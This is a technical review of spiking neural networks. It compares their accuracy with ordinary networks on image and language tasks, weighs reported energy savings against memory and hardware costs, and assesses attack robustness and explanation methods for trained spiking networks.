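The largest spiking language models start from ordinary models. *SpikingBrain* built one with 7 billion parameters and one with 76 billion, both from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, by making two separate changes. The first change did not involve spikes. Standard attention compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of computation in long texts, so *SpikingBrain* replaced most of it with two kinds that need less. One uses only the most recent 4,000 or so tokens, and the other compresses everything earlier into a table of fixed size. The second change, made after further training, rounded activations to spike counts and weights to 8 bits.

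Most of the loss in the smaller model came from the first change. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the 7-billion model scored 65.8 before spikes were added, compared with 74.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. The 76-billion model came closer to its source, scoring 73.6 against 75.3 in a separate run of the test. It still trailed its source on all five tests, although it has more than ten times as many parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. Adding spikes and rounding the weights to 8 bits together lowered the average on seven tests from 70.0 to 68.8 for the smaller model and from 73.0 to 71.3 for the larger one.

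The reported speed gain also comes from the attention mechanism. On an input of a million tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model produced its first token 26.5 times as fast as Qwen2.5-7B on the same GPUs. The reported speedup of more than 100 times at four million tokens relies on an extrapolated time for Qwen2.5-7B.

Only the inputs to the layers that multiply by fixed weights become spikes. The outputs of those layers are graded sums, and the products inside attention, the normalisation and the gating between layers all use graded numbers. The spike threshold is the average size of the activations divided by a constant, so the model must compute the graded values before it can turn them into spikes. Zhou and colleagues object that this conflicts with the idea of a spike-driven network.

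*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which has 5 billion parameters and starts from Qwen3-4B. Its continued training took 14 billion tokens, compared with about 150 billion for the first version. It averages 66.3 on eight general tests, while Qwen3-4B averages 69.6. The gap is larger on a test of finding information in texts of 32,000 tokens, the kind of task for which the team redesigned the attention. The new model scored 50.9 on that test and Qwen3-4B scored 62.3.

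Accuracy fell most on hard reasoning. The reasoning version scored 68.4 on MMLU, against 68.6 for Qwen's, but solved 23% of the problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 73% for Qwen's. Training it to imitate Qwen's reasoning model more closely raised this to 43%. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortage of training problems of similar difficulty.

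Converting the model to 8-bit spike form, by contrast, lowered its average on another set of eight tests only slightly, from 63.9 to 63.5. Qwen3-4B scored 65.9 on the same tests. Pan and colleagues note that the spikes represent the 8-bit numbers exactly, so the small loss comes from rounding to 8 bits.

### Language models trained from scratch

Training a spiking language model from random weights is harder. Tang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to units whose settings are the same for every token. A unit with one fixed threshold tends either to fire at almost every token, which carries no information, or to stop firing, which leaves the surrogate gradient close to zero. In their model, NeuronSpark, each unit computes its leak, input strength and threshold from the current token. Development runs without this feature failed to train stably.

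NeuronSpark has 1.1 billion parameters and averaged 40.0 on eight multiple-choice tests after training on 2.1 billion tokens. Pythia-1B, an ordinary transformer, scored 33.2 after the same number of tokens and 42.0 after its full 300 billion. Tang and colleagues therefore report that their model reaches 95% of Pythia-1B's fully trained score.

Random guessing would average about 34.4 on these tests, because three offer two answer options and five offer four. The early Pythia model was still at the level of guessing. NeuronSpark scored 5.6 points above guessing and the full Pythia 7.6 points above, so NeuronSpark's margin was about three-quarters of the full Pythia's. That is still a good result for so little training text, but NeuronSpark and Pythia learned from different data, and the early Pythia snapshot comes from the first hundredth of a long training run whose settings suited its full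 length. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single seed and did not control the training data.

NeuronSpark also sends few spikes. When a unit's voltage passes its threshold, the unit subtracts the threshold and outputs a graded value based on the remaining voltage. Between many of the model's parts, this output is (1 − β) × (remaining voltage), where β is the share of its voltage that a unit keeps per step. With β = 0.9 and a threshold of 1, a voltage of 0.8 produces an output of 0.08. A voltage of 1.3 triggers a spike, leaves 0.3 and produces 0.03, so the spike affects the output only by lowering it. NeuronSpark is therefore better evidence for selective memory in a network with thresholds than for communication by spikes.

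Language models that use spikes for more of their operations score lower. Zhou and colleagues trained a language model whose attention and other operations run on spikes, and compared it with others of about 100 million parameters on GLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. BERT, which doesn't spike, averaged 79.6. SpikeLM, a spiking model that keeps standard attention and some graded activations, averaged 76.5, and the model by Zhou and colleagues averaged 67.5. A version of BERT with plain leaky units averaged 34.6.

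Their text-generating model, with 400 million parameters, averaged 29.4 on five question-answering tests, compared with 33.2 for an ordinary model with 1.5 billion parameters, a gap they call narrow. Guessing would score about 30, so the tests detected almost no learning in the spiking model, and the gap is little evidence about the effect of spikes. With 1 billion parameters and five times as much text, the spiking design scored 35.5.

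### Resistance to adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly to cause an error, for instance by changing a photograph's brightness too little for a person to notice. The simplest attack computes how the network's error would change with each pixel and moves every pixel a small step in the harmful direction:

altered pixel = pixel + ε × sign(slope of the error).

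If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, a pixel of 0.50 becomes 0.53 or 0.47. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the slope after each one.

Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) note in *Attacking the Spike* that earlier studies had found spiking networks more robust than ordinary ones. Rounding could plausibly explain this. A unit with no leak and a threshold of 1 sends one spike over four steps for any steady input from 0.25 to just under 0.5, so raising the input from 0.40 to 0.43 has no effect. But raising it from 0.49 to 0.52 adds a spike. Low-precision ordinary units round in the same way.

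A spiking network may also look robust because the attack is weak. An attacker needs a surrogate gradient for the spikes, just as someone training the network does. If the surrogate is poor, the computed gradient points in unhelpful directions and the attack fails.

Xu and colleagues tested this on 19 models and three image datasets. The success of an attack depended heavily on the choice of surrogate, even against networks trained with adversarial images as a defence. Some of the apparent robustness therefore came from weak attacks. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed a similar problem in ordinary networks. Several published defences had worked only by hiding the gradients that attacks use, and the three researchers broke most of these defences by approximating the gradients.

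Attacks also transfer poorly between ordinary and spiking networks, so a spiking network can look robust if researchers test it only with images made to fool ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues designed an attack that combines several surrogates and, where needed, the slopes of several networks. Against groups of spiking networks with adversarial training, it was three times as effective as Auto-PGD, a strong standard attack. Their experiments cover ordinary images with direct coding. Event-camera data need other methods because an attacker can only add or remove whole events.

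### Scores side by side

The ordinary results below come from the closest comparison available. Only the photograph and GLUE rows compare models of about the same size.

| Task | Spiking result | Ordinary result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, CIFAR-10 | 95.95% with leaky units, 96.27% with adaptive units | 96.73% | Ordinary slightly ahead |
| Small photographs, CIFAR-100 | 80.37% with leaky units, 81.11% with adaptive units | 81.02% | Level with adaptive units |
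| Shuffled digits, read as a sequence | 98.46% | 99.10% | Ordinary slightly ahead |
| Photographs, read as a sequence | 85.61% | 85.62% | Level |
| Event-camera recordings, CIFAR10-DVS | 84.0% with direct training, 89.8% with transfer learning | None in the benchmark | Unsettled |
| Spoken words | Above the first ordinary scores from 2020 | No matched recent model | Unsettled |
| Language, SpikingBrain 7B | 65.8 on MMLU before spikes; spikes and 8-bit weights lower a seven-test average by 1.2 | 74.2 on MMLU | Ordinary ahead, mostly because of the changed attention |
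| Language, SpikingBrain2.0 | 63.5 on average | 65.9 | Ordinary ahead; spikes cost 0.4 |
| Language from scratch, NeuronSpark | 40.0 on average | 33.2 after equal text, 42.0 fully trained | Promising, but the training data differ |
| Language understanding, GLUE | 67.5 on average with spikes throughout | 79.6 | Ordinary clearly ahead |
| Adversarial images | Depends strongly on the attacker's surrogate | No matched test under equally strong attacks | Advantage unproven |

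## Energy use, counted fairly

On most accuracy tests, spiking networks at best match ordinary ones, so the practical argument for them is mainly that they use less energy. Wang (2026) notes in *The Sparsity Ceiling* that many papers report energy savings of 10 to 100 times. These figures usually come from multiplying the number of arithmetic operations by a standard energy per operation, not from measurements on a chip.

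### The usual calculation

Each connection in an ordinary network takes a multiplication and an addition, together called a multiply-add, while a spike takes only an addition. The usual prices come from a 2014 survey by the engineer Mark Horowitz: on a 45-nanometre chip, a multiply-add on 32-bit numbers takes 4.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule, pJ) and an addition takes 0.9. The estimate is then

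ordinary energy = 4.6 pJ × connections

spiking energy = 0.9 pJ × connections × T × firing rate.

For a layer with a million connections, the ordinary network needs 4.6 microjoules (µJ). A spiking network with four time steps and a firing rate of 10% does 400,000 additions, which take 0.36 µJ, almost 13 times less. Even with a million additions, the spiking network would still use about five times less energy by this formula, because an addition takes less energy than the multiply-and-add operation an ordinary network uses.

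The calculation leaves out the energy used by memory. The chip must fetch a weight for each spike, and one input can send several spikes. A spiking unit also has to store its voltage between steps. In *STEP*, Shen and colleagues use a figure of 3.12 pJ per bit for a 16-megabyte cache, so reading one 32-bit number takes about 100 pJ, more than a hundred times the energy of the addition.

The choice of baseline matters as much. Engineers routinely run ordinary networks with 8-bit numbers, and an 8-bit multiply-add is estimated to use about 0.23 pJ on the same generation of chips. Rounding to 8 bits cuts the ordinary network's arithmetic energy by a factor of twenty, more than the spiking network saved in the example. Spiking networks can also use low-precision additions, at about 0.03 pJ each, but when arithmetic uses so little energy, most of the energy goes to moving data.

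Shen and colleagues estimated the effect for three versions of a transformer with about 30 million parameters. The figures are in millijoules (mJ).

| Version | Arithmetic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 41.77 | 1.39 | 43.16 |
| Quantized | 16.34 | 0.17 | 16.51 |
| Spiking | 11.57 | 5.59 | 17.16 |

The spiking version uses 60% less energy than the full-precision network but 4% more than the quantized one. Its memory energy is about four times the full-precision network's, as expected if it stores a 32-bit voltage for every unit at each of four time steps. The quantized network stores only short, rounded outputs.

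A 4% gap is too small to rank the two. The estimate assumes that the quantized network runs on hardware that splits each multiplication into additions and skips the zero bits, and that each addition uses 0.9 pJ, the figure for 32-bit numbers. It also leaves out the energy used to fetch weights.

### The firing-rate condition

Yan and colleagues built a fuller model. They compare each spiking network with its quantized equivalent, which has the same layout and weights. For one unit with N inputs, the arithmetic takes

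quantized: N(1 − γ)E_mac + 2E_add

spiking: N·T·s·E_add + T(E_add + s·E_add + E_read + E_write).

Here γ is the share of the quantized network's signals that are zero, s is the firing rate, and E_mac and E_add are the energies of a multiply-add and an addition. The quantized unit does one multiply-add per non-zero input, then two comparisons to keep its output in range. The spiking unit adds a weight for every spike that arrives. At each step it also reads its voltage, compares it with the threshold and writes it back. If it fires, it also subtracts the threshold. Yan and colleagues assign comparisons and subtractions the same energy as additions.

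The second part of the spiking formula does not grow with N, so it matters little for a unit with thousands of inputs. Without the small terms, the spiking unit uses less energy when

T × s ≲ k × (1 − γ),

where k is E_mac divided by E_add. Suppose that k is 5 and that 20% of the quantized network's signals are non-zero. The right side is then 1, and a spiking network with five steps saves arithmetic energy as long as its firing rate stays below 20%.

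The two sides of the condition are linked because a larger value takes more spikes. A non-zero signal takes between 1 and T spikes. If the values are spread evenly over this range, the average is (T + 1)/2 spikes, and the spiking network saves arithmetic energy only if k is greater than (T + 1)/2. At T = 5, a multiply-add must therefore use more than three times the energy of an addition.

Moving signals between a chip's cores tightens the limit much further. A chip can send messages only for non-zero signals, but each message must carry routing information. Yan and colleagues estimate that this takes 3 pJ per bit, based on Intel's Loihi research chip. The chip can instead stream every value, including zeros, at 0.25 pJ per bit. With T = 5, the quantized signals have 3 bits, so streaming them takes 0.75 pJ per input. At a firing rate of s, the spiking network sends an average of 5s one-bit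 messages per input, which take 15s pJ. The two methods use equal energy at a firing rate of 5%.

The spiking network also fetches fewer weights, because it needs a weight only when a spike arrives, while the quantized network in streaming mode fetches every weight. Including the energy for fetching weights and for arithmetic raises the break-even point to 5.7%. This is Yan and colleagues' main result, for units with 4,096 inputs, 4-bit weights and a quantized network with 80% zeros.

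They then varied each energy estimate by 50% in both directions. Changing the energy for moving signals shifted the break-even point to anywhere from 3.4% to 10.8%. Changing the energy for an addition or a multiply-add shifted it by at most 0.05 percentage points, so the two figures central to the usual calculation hardly affect the result here. The number of steps matters far more. With 8-bit weights, the break-even point is 29.7% at one step and 8.2% at three.

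Yan and colleagues also put the measured activity of trained networks into the model. Within each pair, accuracy was nearly the same.

| Network and task | T | Firing rate | Spiking energy ÷ quantized energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8.2% | 2.24 |
| RepVGG, ImageNet | 10 | 12.4% | 2.23 |
| Language model, film reviews | 3 | 34.0% | 1.50 |
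| Language model, film reviews | 15 | 30.4% | 3.76 |

The spiking version of VGG16, a convolutional image network, matches the quantized version's energy use only when its firing rate is as low as 5.5%. Convolution uses each fetched weight many times, so fetching fewer weights saves little. Language models fire so often that both versions use less energy by streaming every value than by sending only the nonzero ones. At 15 steps, the spiking version sends 15 bits where the quantized version sends 4. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at that setting, the spiking version uses an estimated 3.79 times as much energy.

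Better hardware could reverse some of these results. In 12 VGG16 comparisons, the spiking network used less energy in all 12 when a message took no more energy per bit than streaming, in 11 when it took four times as much, and in only one when it took twelve times as much, as the model assumes. Encoding each value in the timing of a single spike instead of a spike count also helped, and the spiking network then used less energy in five of six comparisons on CIFAR-10 and two of six on CIFAR-100. However, Yan and colleagues recalculated the energy for this test from recorded activity, so it does not show whether a network trained with such a code would be as accurate. The model also leaves out the energy for scheduling and routing control, and this omission may slightly favour the spiking network.

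### How rarely a network can fire

A limit near 5% is useful only if networks can meet it. To test this, Wang replaced a network's ordinary hidden units with spiking ones, kept the rest of the design fixed, and added a training penalty that pulls the firing rate towards a target from above and below. A penalty that only pushed the rate down had stopped the network from firing.

On photographs of clothing, the penalty lowered firing from as much as 27% to the target of 5%. Accuracy was 76.6% with the penalty and 74.7% without it, and the claim that sparse firing does not impair perception is based on this result. The ordinary network scored 88.1%, so even without the penalty the spiking network was 13.4 points behind, a far larger loss than the penalty could have caused.

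By the usual estimates of energy per operation, the sparse network used about a fifth of the ordinary network's energy. It did about as many additions as the ordinary network did multiply-adds, so the whole saving came from the assumed energy ratio of 4.6 to 0.9 between a multiply-add and an addition. Without the penalty, the spiking network did nearly twice as many operations as the ordinary one and still appeared 2.7 times as efficient. The input layer accounted for 61% of the sparse network's operations because the network received the same image at all ten time steps. An event camera would avoid this repetition, but Wang did not test one.

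In a recurrent network that predicted text one character at a time, a target of 10% lowered firing only from 63% to 50%. The network needed 3.48 bits per character, where lower is better, and the ordinary one needed 2.62. Wang's explanation is that a recurrent network has to hold everything it remembers in its current pattern of spikes. If at most a share ρ of H units can fire, with ρ below one half, the number of distinct patterns is at most

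2^(H × h(ρ)), where h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

Storing 64 bits in 128 units requires a binary entropy h(ρ) of 0.5, where ρ is the fraction of units that fire, so ρ must be at least 11%. With 1,024 units, under 1% is enough. Consistent with this, on a task of copying a list of symbols, longer lists needed higher firing rates for good accuracy, and wider networks performed better at a fixed rate.

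The bound supports a minimum firing rate but not the specific figure of 50%. A network that fires half the time can hold one bit per unit, and Wang did not show that the text task needs that much. One penalty produced the 50% rate in one small model, and a different training method might produce a lower rate.

A penalty on firing lowered a small spiking transformer's firing rate to 2% and barely worsened its predictions, from 3.55 to 3.57 bits per character. The ordinary transformer did better, at 3.05. A transformer can work with such sparse signals because it keeps a record of every earlier token, but that record grows with the text, and neuromorphic chips have little memory. Sparse firing is also possible in much larger transformers. In *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, Xu and colleagues lowered the firing rate from about 50% to 10% in one example by clipping small voltages to zero.

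### From estimates to measurements

Real chips use much more energy per spike than the usual calculation assumes. *SpikeBill* (2026), a cost simulator for spiking models, lists 24 to 34 pJ per spike per connection on the first Loihi chip. Each neuron uses another 51 pJ per step, whether or not it is active, and the chip draws about 70 milliwatts just from being switched on. At 24 pJ each, the 400,000 additions in the earlier example take 9.6 µJ instead of 0.36 µJ. The ordinary network's 4.6 µJ also leaves out memory, so a fair comparison requires measurements on both chips.

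Some reported energy figures are calculated rather than measured. *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025) gives 0.82 µJ per input for Loihi, 22 µJ for SpiNNaker2 and 0.6 µJ for a GPU, all calculated from published energy figures per operation. A GPU drawing 50 watts would have to process more than 80 million inputs a second to reach 0.6 µJ. According to *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026), SpiNNaker2, a chip with many processor cores that runs both spiking and ordinary networks, can simulate more than 150,000 neurons and 1.8 billion synaptic events a second, but the energy per answer can't be calculated from speed alone.

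Measured comparisons can be unfair in other ways. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) compares the power of the Loihi 2 chip alone with that of the entire processor package on an Nvidia Jetson board, a small computer with a GPU, as the paper acknowledges. Batch size also matters, because a GPU is efficient only when it has enough work. In *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025), where networks recognised spoken digits that had been turned into spikes, processing many recordings at once cut the Jetson's energy use per recording by up to 20 times but made the wait for results longer. Spiking networks with varied signal delays benefit less from processing in batches. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) reports that adding delays raised the Jetson's energy use about sixfold.

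*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (Pierro, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the result depends on the conditions. The team trained networks to remove noise from speech, which arrives in frames 8 milliseconds apart. A network with 90% of its weights removed ran on Loihi 2, and a smaller dense network of similar quality ran on a Jetson.

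| Condition | Loihi 2 | Jetson |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per frame while computing, Jetson taking 10 frames at once | 13 µJ | 1,936 µJ |
| Energy per frame at the speed of live speech | 1,128 µJ | 3,720 µJ |
| Energy per 30-second recording, Jetson taking 256 at once | 185.8 mJ | 5.89 mJ |

Loihi 2 uses 149 times less energy in the first row and about 3 times less in the second, while in the last row the Jetson uses about 32 times less. Loihi 2's advantage shrinks between the first two rows because the second includes idle time, which Pierro and colleagues added in a calculation based on power measurements. Loihi 2 finishes a frame in 76 microseconds and is idle for the remaining 99% of the time, so nearly all of the 1,128 µJ is standby energy.

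This is also weak evidence about spikes. The network on Loihi 2 sends graded 16-bit messages and skips the zeros, so its savings come from sparsity and from keeping memory next to the computing units. The Jetson ran 32-bit numbers because Pierro and colleagues' low-precision version was no faster there. They say a better-optimised low-precision version might narrow the gap. IBM's NorthPole chip also keeps memory next to its computing units, without relying strictly on spikes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts NorthPole's energy efficiency on image recognition at up to five times that of Nvidia's H100 GPU.

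A chip that uses less energy can also be slower. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) compares Loihi 2 with a GPU at describing an image using as few active features as possible. The GPU was much faster, but Loihi 2 used substantially less dynamic energy, which is the energy a chip draws beyond what it uses when idle.

### Where spiking hardware wins

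The strongest measured case for spiking networks saving energy involves a device that listens all the time. *NeuroBench* (2023), a benchmark from a large group of neuromorphic researchers, includes the task of identifying a setting (airport, street, bus or park) from one second of sound. A spiking network on Xylo, a small audio chip made by SynSense, scored 79.90%, and an ordinary convolutional network on an Arduino microcontroller board scored 79.64%. Each decision used 0.028 mJ of dynamic energy on Xylo and 0.934 mJ on the Arduino, a 33-fold difference.

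Subtracting idle power understates Xylo's advantage in a device that is always on. Xylo draws 0.35 mW when idle, and the Arduino board draws 79 mW. Part of this gap arises because the Arduino figure covers the whole board and the Xylo figure covers only the chip. Xylo is also a specialised audio chip and the Arduino's processor is general-purpose, so a specialised chip running a quantized network would be a better control for the effect of the spikes.

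Speck, a chip that combines an event camera with a spiking processor, is a similar example from vision. It has almost nothing to compute when nothing moves in front of the camera. Xu and colleagues, in *SpikeMLLM*, cite a power draw of about 0.42 mW on standby and 0.7 to 15 mW in typical use.

*NeuroBench* reports that spiking networks did fewer operations than ordinary ones on one task and more on another. The first task was to predict a monkey's movements from recordings of its brain, 250 times a second. The spiking network did 276 additions per prediction and the ordinary one did 3,836 multiply-adds, and both explained 59.3% of the variation. Only about 0.3% of the spiking network's units fired at any step. The second task used fixed-length recordings of spoken keywords. The spiking network ran 200 times per recording and did 73 million additions, more than the ordinary network's total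 of multiply-adds.

The benchmark also includes a search problem where the goal is to choose as many points in a network as possible with no two connected. Loihi 2 drew 37 times less power than a desktop processor and solved larger problems within a hundredth of a second. When both had ten seconds or more, the desktop processor found better answers.

### Language models and the forty-fold claim

The SpikingBrain paper estimates that spikes could cut the energy use of its language models by a factor of 43. The calculation uses the same method as the simple formula, with lower energy figures per operation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, each value takes 1.13 spikes on average, and an 8-bit addition takes 0.03 pJ, which gives 0.034 pJ per connection. A 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5 pJ, or about 43 times as much. An 8-bit multiply-add takes 0.23 pJ, so the saving over the quantized baseline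 is a factor of 6.8.

Neither figure includes memory access. Yan and colleagues use a figure of about 1,300 pJ per 64 bits for off-chip memory, at which fetching one 8-bit weight takes some 160 pJ, thousands of times more than the addition. A chip can reduce the energy per input by using each fetched weight for many inputs. Spikes reduce the energy used to fetch weights only when a whole channel stays silent, which lets the chip skip that channel's weights. Since 18.4% of channels stay silent, the saving would be less than a fifth if fetching weights used most of the energy. The SpikingBrain team calls its assumptions idealised and notes that memory chips deliver data in blocks, so a chip may have to fetch a silent channel's weights along with those of its active neighbours.

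The team ran its models on GPUs, which process the spike counts as ordinary integers, so using spikes did not change the time to the first token. For the successor model, Pan and colleagues designed a hardware architecture that replaces 8-bit matrix multiplication with sparse integer additions.

*SpikeMLLM* (Xu and colleagues) cites two other language models run on specialised hardware. One, a spiking model with about 1.5 billion parameters, ran on a reprogrammable chip that was 19.8 times as energy-efficient as a GPU. The other ran on several Loihi 2 chips and used up to 10 times less energy than small GPUs. The Loihi 2 model sends 16-bit signals and replaces matrix multiplication with simpler operations, so spikes alone cannot explain its advantage. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) compares a model of the same type with standard transformers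 on a Jetson, but it measures energy per token for the Jetson and estimates it for Loihi 2.

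## Explaining what a trained spiking network does

People may need to check the decisions of a low-power chip that monitors sound or video all day, so several teams have built tools for explaining what a trained spiking network does. Researchers disagree about how well these tools work. *Explainability Techniques and Training Strategies for Spiking Neural Networks*, a 2025 survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, credits recent methods with improving accuracy and efficiency "while maintaining or enhancing model transparency". The people who build the tools are less optimistic. *SVEBI* (2025), by De Laet, Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues, calls research on interpreting these networks "almost non-existent" and counts only three notable earlier works. *The Neural Division of Labor* calls the task exceedingly difficult.

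The survey lists methods that include heat maps and rule extraction, but the existence of a method does not show that its explanations are correct. *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) notes that some early methods worked only for the architecture they were built around. One of them applied only to a network with no hidden layers.

### Heat maps from spike timing

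Most of the tools produce heat maps, which mark the parts of an input that mattered to one decision. Grad-CAM, a common method for ordinary image networks, calculates how strongly each channel of a convolutional layer (the responses of one pattern detector across the image) affects the score of a chosen class. It then adds up the channels' activity, weighted by those effects. This calculation needs slopes, and a spiking network has only surrogate slopes. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives this as the reason why such methods "remain elusive for spiking systems".

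Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, found that Grad-CAM with surrogate slopes produced blurred maps, which they attribute to errors that pile up from layer to layer. Their alternative, the Spike Activation Map, uses no slopes. It relies on an observation from biology: spikes in quick succession are more likely to make the next neuron fire. At time t, each neuron gets a score based on its own earlier spikes, at times t′:

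score = sum over earlier spikes of e^(−γ(t − t′)).

The setting γ controls how fast old spikes lose influence. With γ = 0.5, a neuron that spiked one and two steps ago scores 0.97, and one that spiked six and eight steps ago scores 0.07. The heat at each location is the total score of the neurons there that spike at time t. This gives one map per time step for any convolutional layer.

Kim and Panda tested the maps on spiking versions of VGG11, an image network with 11 layers of weights, using Tiny ImageNet. Their reference was a Grad-CAM map from an ordinary VGG11. They defined the error as the mismatch between the reference and the spiking map from the best-matching time step. Networks trained with surrogate gradients had lower errors than converted ones, so Kim and Panda concluded that the surrogate-trained networks were more interpretable.

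This test gives a high error when a map is wrong, but also when the map is correct and the spiking network uses different parts of the image. The error also fell as the networks became more accurate. When units kept 70% of their voltage per step, accuracy was 47.5% and the error in layer 8 was 0.98. When they kept 90%, accuracy was 56.6% and the error was 0.91. A low error may therefore mean that a network is better trained, not that it is easier to interpret.

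In another experiment, the spiking network's maps changed less than the ordinary network's when an attacker altered the images slightly. But Kim and Panda also used a different mapping method for each network. A Spike Activation Map does not use the class scores, so it can stay the same while the network's answer changes. De Laet and colleagues similarly note that the map shows where the network is active, which may not be the region that supports the predicted class.

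Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023), in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, objected that Kim and Panda had checked their maps only against Grad-CAM. They returned to gradients and accepted the surrogate approximation. Their simpler method, SNN-Grad, measures how the spike count of the winning output neuron changes with each input spike. SNN-IG adds up these gradients along a path from an empty input to the full one. To test the maps, they altered the pixels or spikes marked as most important and measured how much accuracy the same network lost. On CIFAR-10 and on event-camera recordings of hand gestures, their methods beat the existing ones for spiking networks. They also took much less computing time than methods that treat the network as a black box and try many altered inputs.

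They also found that the spike code noticeably affects which parts of an input are rated as important. An explanation of a spiking network therefore depends partly on how the designer converted the input into spikes, a choice that does not arise when an ordinary network receives the pixels directly.

### Sensor readings and the meaning of silence

In *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023) applied their method, Temporal Spike Attribution, to time series. It combines the same kind of score as the Spike Activation Map with the network's weights and output. Suppose a bed sensor with a score of 0.9 connects, with a weight of 0.5, to a hidden neuron with a score of 0.6, which connects to the output for "sleeping" with a weight of 0.8. This path contributes 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.216. The method adds up the contributions of all such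 paths and multiplies the total by the probability that the network gives to sleeping. The result is a positive or negative number for each sensor, moment and class.

One version of the method also counts the time steps when a neuron doesn't spike. Each of these steps subtracts a small amount from the neuron's score, because the voltage of the next neuron decays when no input arrives. The absence of spikes can be enough to identify a class. In the team's artificial dataset, two sensors are each on or off, and each of the four combinations is a class. When both are off, a map built from spikes alone has nothing to mark on either sensor.

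The real dataset came from on-off sensors in the homes of two people, recorded over 35 days. Three fully connected networks of different depths, with at most 100 units in a hidden layer, classified the current activity, such as sleeping or having breakfast. They reached a balanced accuracy of 50% to 52%, compared with 9% for always predicting the most common activity. For 180 moments, Nguyen and colleagues inverted the stretches of input that each explanation method ranked highest, one after another, and measured how quickly the network's performance fell. A lower score means a faster fall and a better explanation.

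| Network | Spike Activation Map | Temporal Spike Attribution, spikes only | Temporal Spike Attribution, spikes and silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Middle | 0.655 | 0.633 | 0.170 |
| Deepest | 0.377 | 0.505 | 0.154 |

Adding the weights clearly helped only in the shallowest network, while counting silence helped in all three. However, the test may favour the version that counts silence, because inverting a silent stretch switches a sensor on for up to ten seconds, which probably disturbs a network more than removing a few spikes does.

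A second test shuffled the inputs that a method had scored at exactly zero and checked whether the network's answers stayed the same. The version that counts silence scored between 0.96 and 1.00, and the Spike Activation Map between 0.55 and 0.65. But a method that gives silent moments a score leaves few inputs at exactly zero, so the test shuffles less, and a map that marked every input as slightly important would get a perfect result.

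The method works less well in deeper networks, where multiplying by many weights smaller than 1 shrinks the scores. The scores in these networks also tended to flip between positive and negative from one moment to the next.

### A few decisive filters

Heat maps explain one decision at a time. SVEBI, a method from De Laet and colleagues, also looks for the parts of the network used to recognize each class. It adapts a method for ordinary networks and needs a trained spiking image network and its training images.

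For each image, SVEBI averages the spikes of every filter (one of a convolutional layer's pattern detectors) over the time steps, which gives each filter one response per image. It then looks for weights W that predict the network's answers L from the responses X by minimising

‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖².

The absolute weights for each class can add up to at most a limit μ, which forces most of them to zero. The filters with a non-zero weight for "zebra" are the ones relevant to that class. SVEBI shows what such a filter responds to by averaging the image patches that excite it most. It makes a heat map by adding up the responses, in one layer, of the filters relevant to the predicted class.

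De Laet and colleagues tried this on a four-layer network that classified handwritten digits with 98.8% accuracy, and on a spiking version of VGG19. The larger network started from the weights of an ordinary VGG19 trained on ImageNet, and after further training it classified photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 89.8% accuracy. Of its 392 relevant filters, 318 were in the last of its 16 convolutional layers. Averaged patches for tigers, zebras and leopards showed fur patterns. Some patches for polar bears and dolphins showed the animals' usual surroundings in photographs, which suggests that the network relies partly on the background.

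The team also ran an ablation test, silencing a class's relevant filters and measuring accuracy on that class, then doing the same with an equal number of random filters. At all 50 values of μ, and in both networks, accuracy fell substantially further when the relevant filters were silenced. This is the only test among these methods that intervenes inside a spiking network to check an explanation. The random filters matched the relevant ones in number but, as far as the paper describes, not in layer. Random filters from the last layer would be a stricter control, since most of the relevant ones are there.

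The team scored the heat maps in two ways. Insertion starts from a blurred or black image and adds pixels in order of importance, so a higher score is better. Deletion blackens pixels in the same order, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Digits, insertion | Digits, deletion | Animals, insertion | Animals, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNN-Grad | 0.820 | 0.329 | 0.275 | 0.209 |
| SNN-IG | 0.781 | 0.168 | 0.359 | 0.128 |
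| SVEBI | 0.846 | 0.352 | 0.758 | 0.197 |

SVEBI scored best on insertion and SNN-IG on deletion, on both datasets. De Laet and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how smooth the maps are. SVEBI's maps are smooth, so insertion reveals connected patches that the network can recognise, while the gradient maps consist of scattered pixels, so deletion damages the image in many places at once. If so, the scores partly measure smoothness, and neither shows which map is more faithful to the network.

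Averaging over time also discards the order of the spikes, as the team acknowledges. It leaves each unit's spike count divided by the number of steps, which is the same kind of rounded number that a quantized network passes on. SVEBI therefore doesn't use spike order, the feature that makes the network a spiking one.

### Decisions explained by a logic solver

Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) give explanations with a mathematical guarantee in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*. Their networks have no leak, and their weights are limited to either 0 and 1 or −1, 0 and 1. This lets them express the whole network in logic, with one true-or-false variable for each neuron at each time step.

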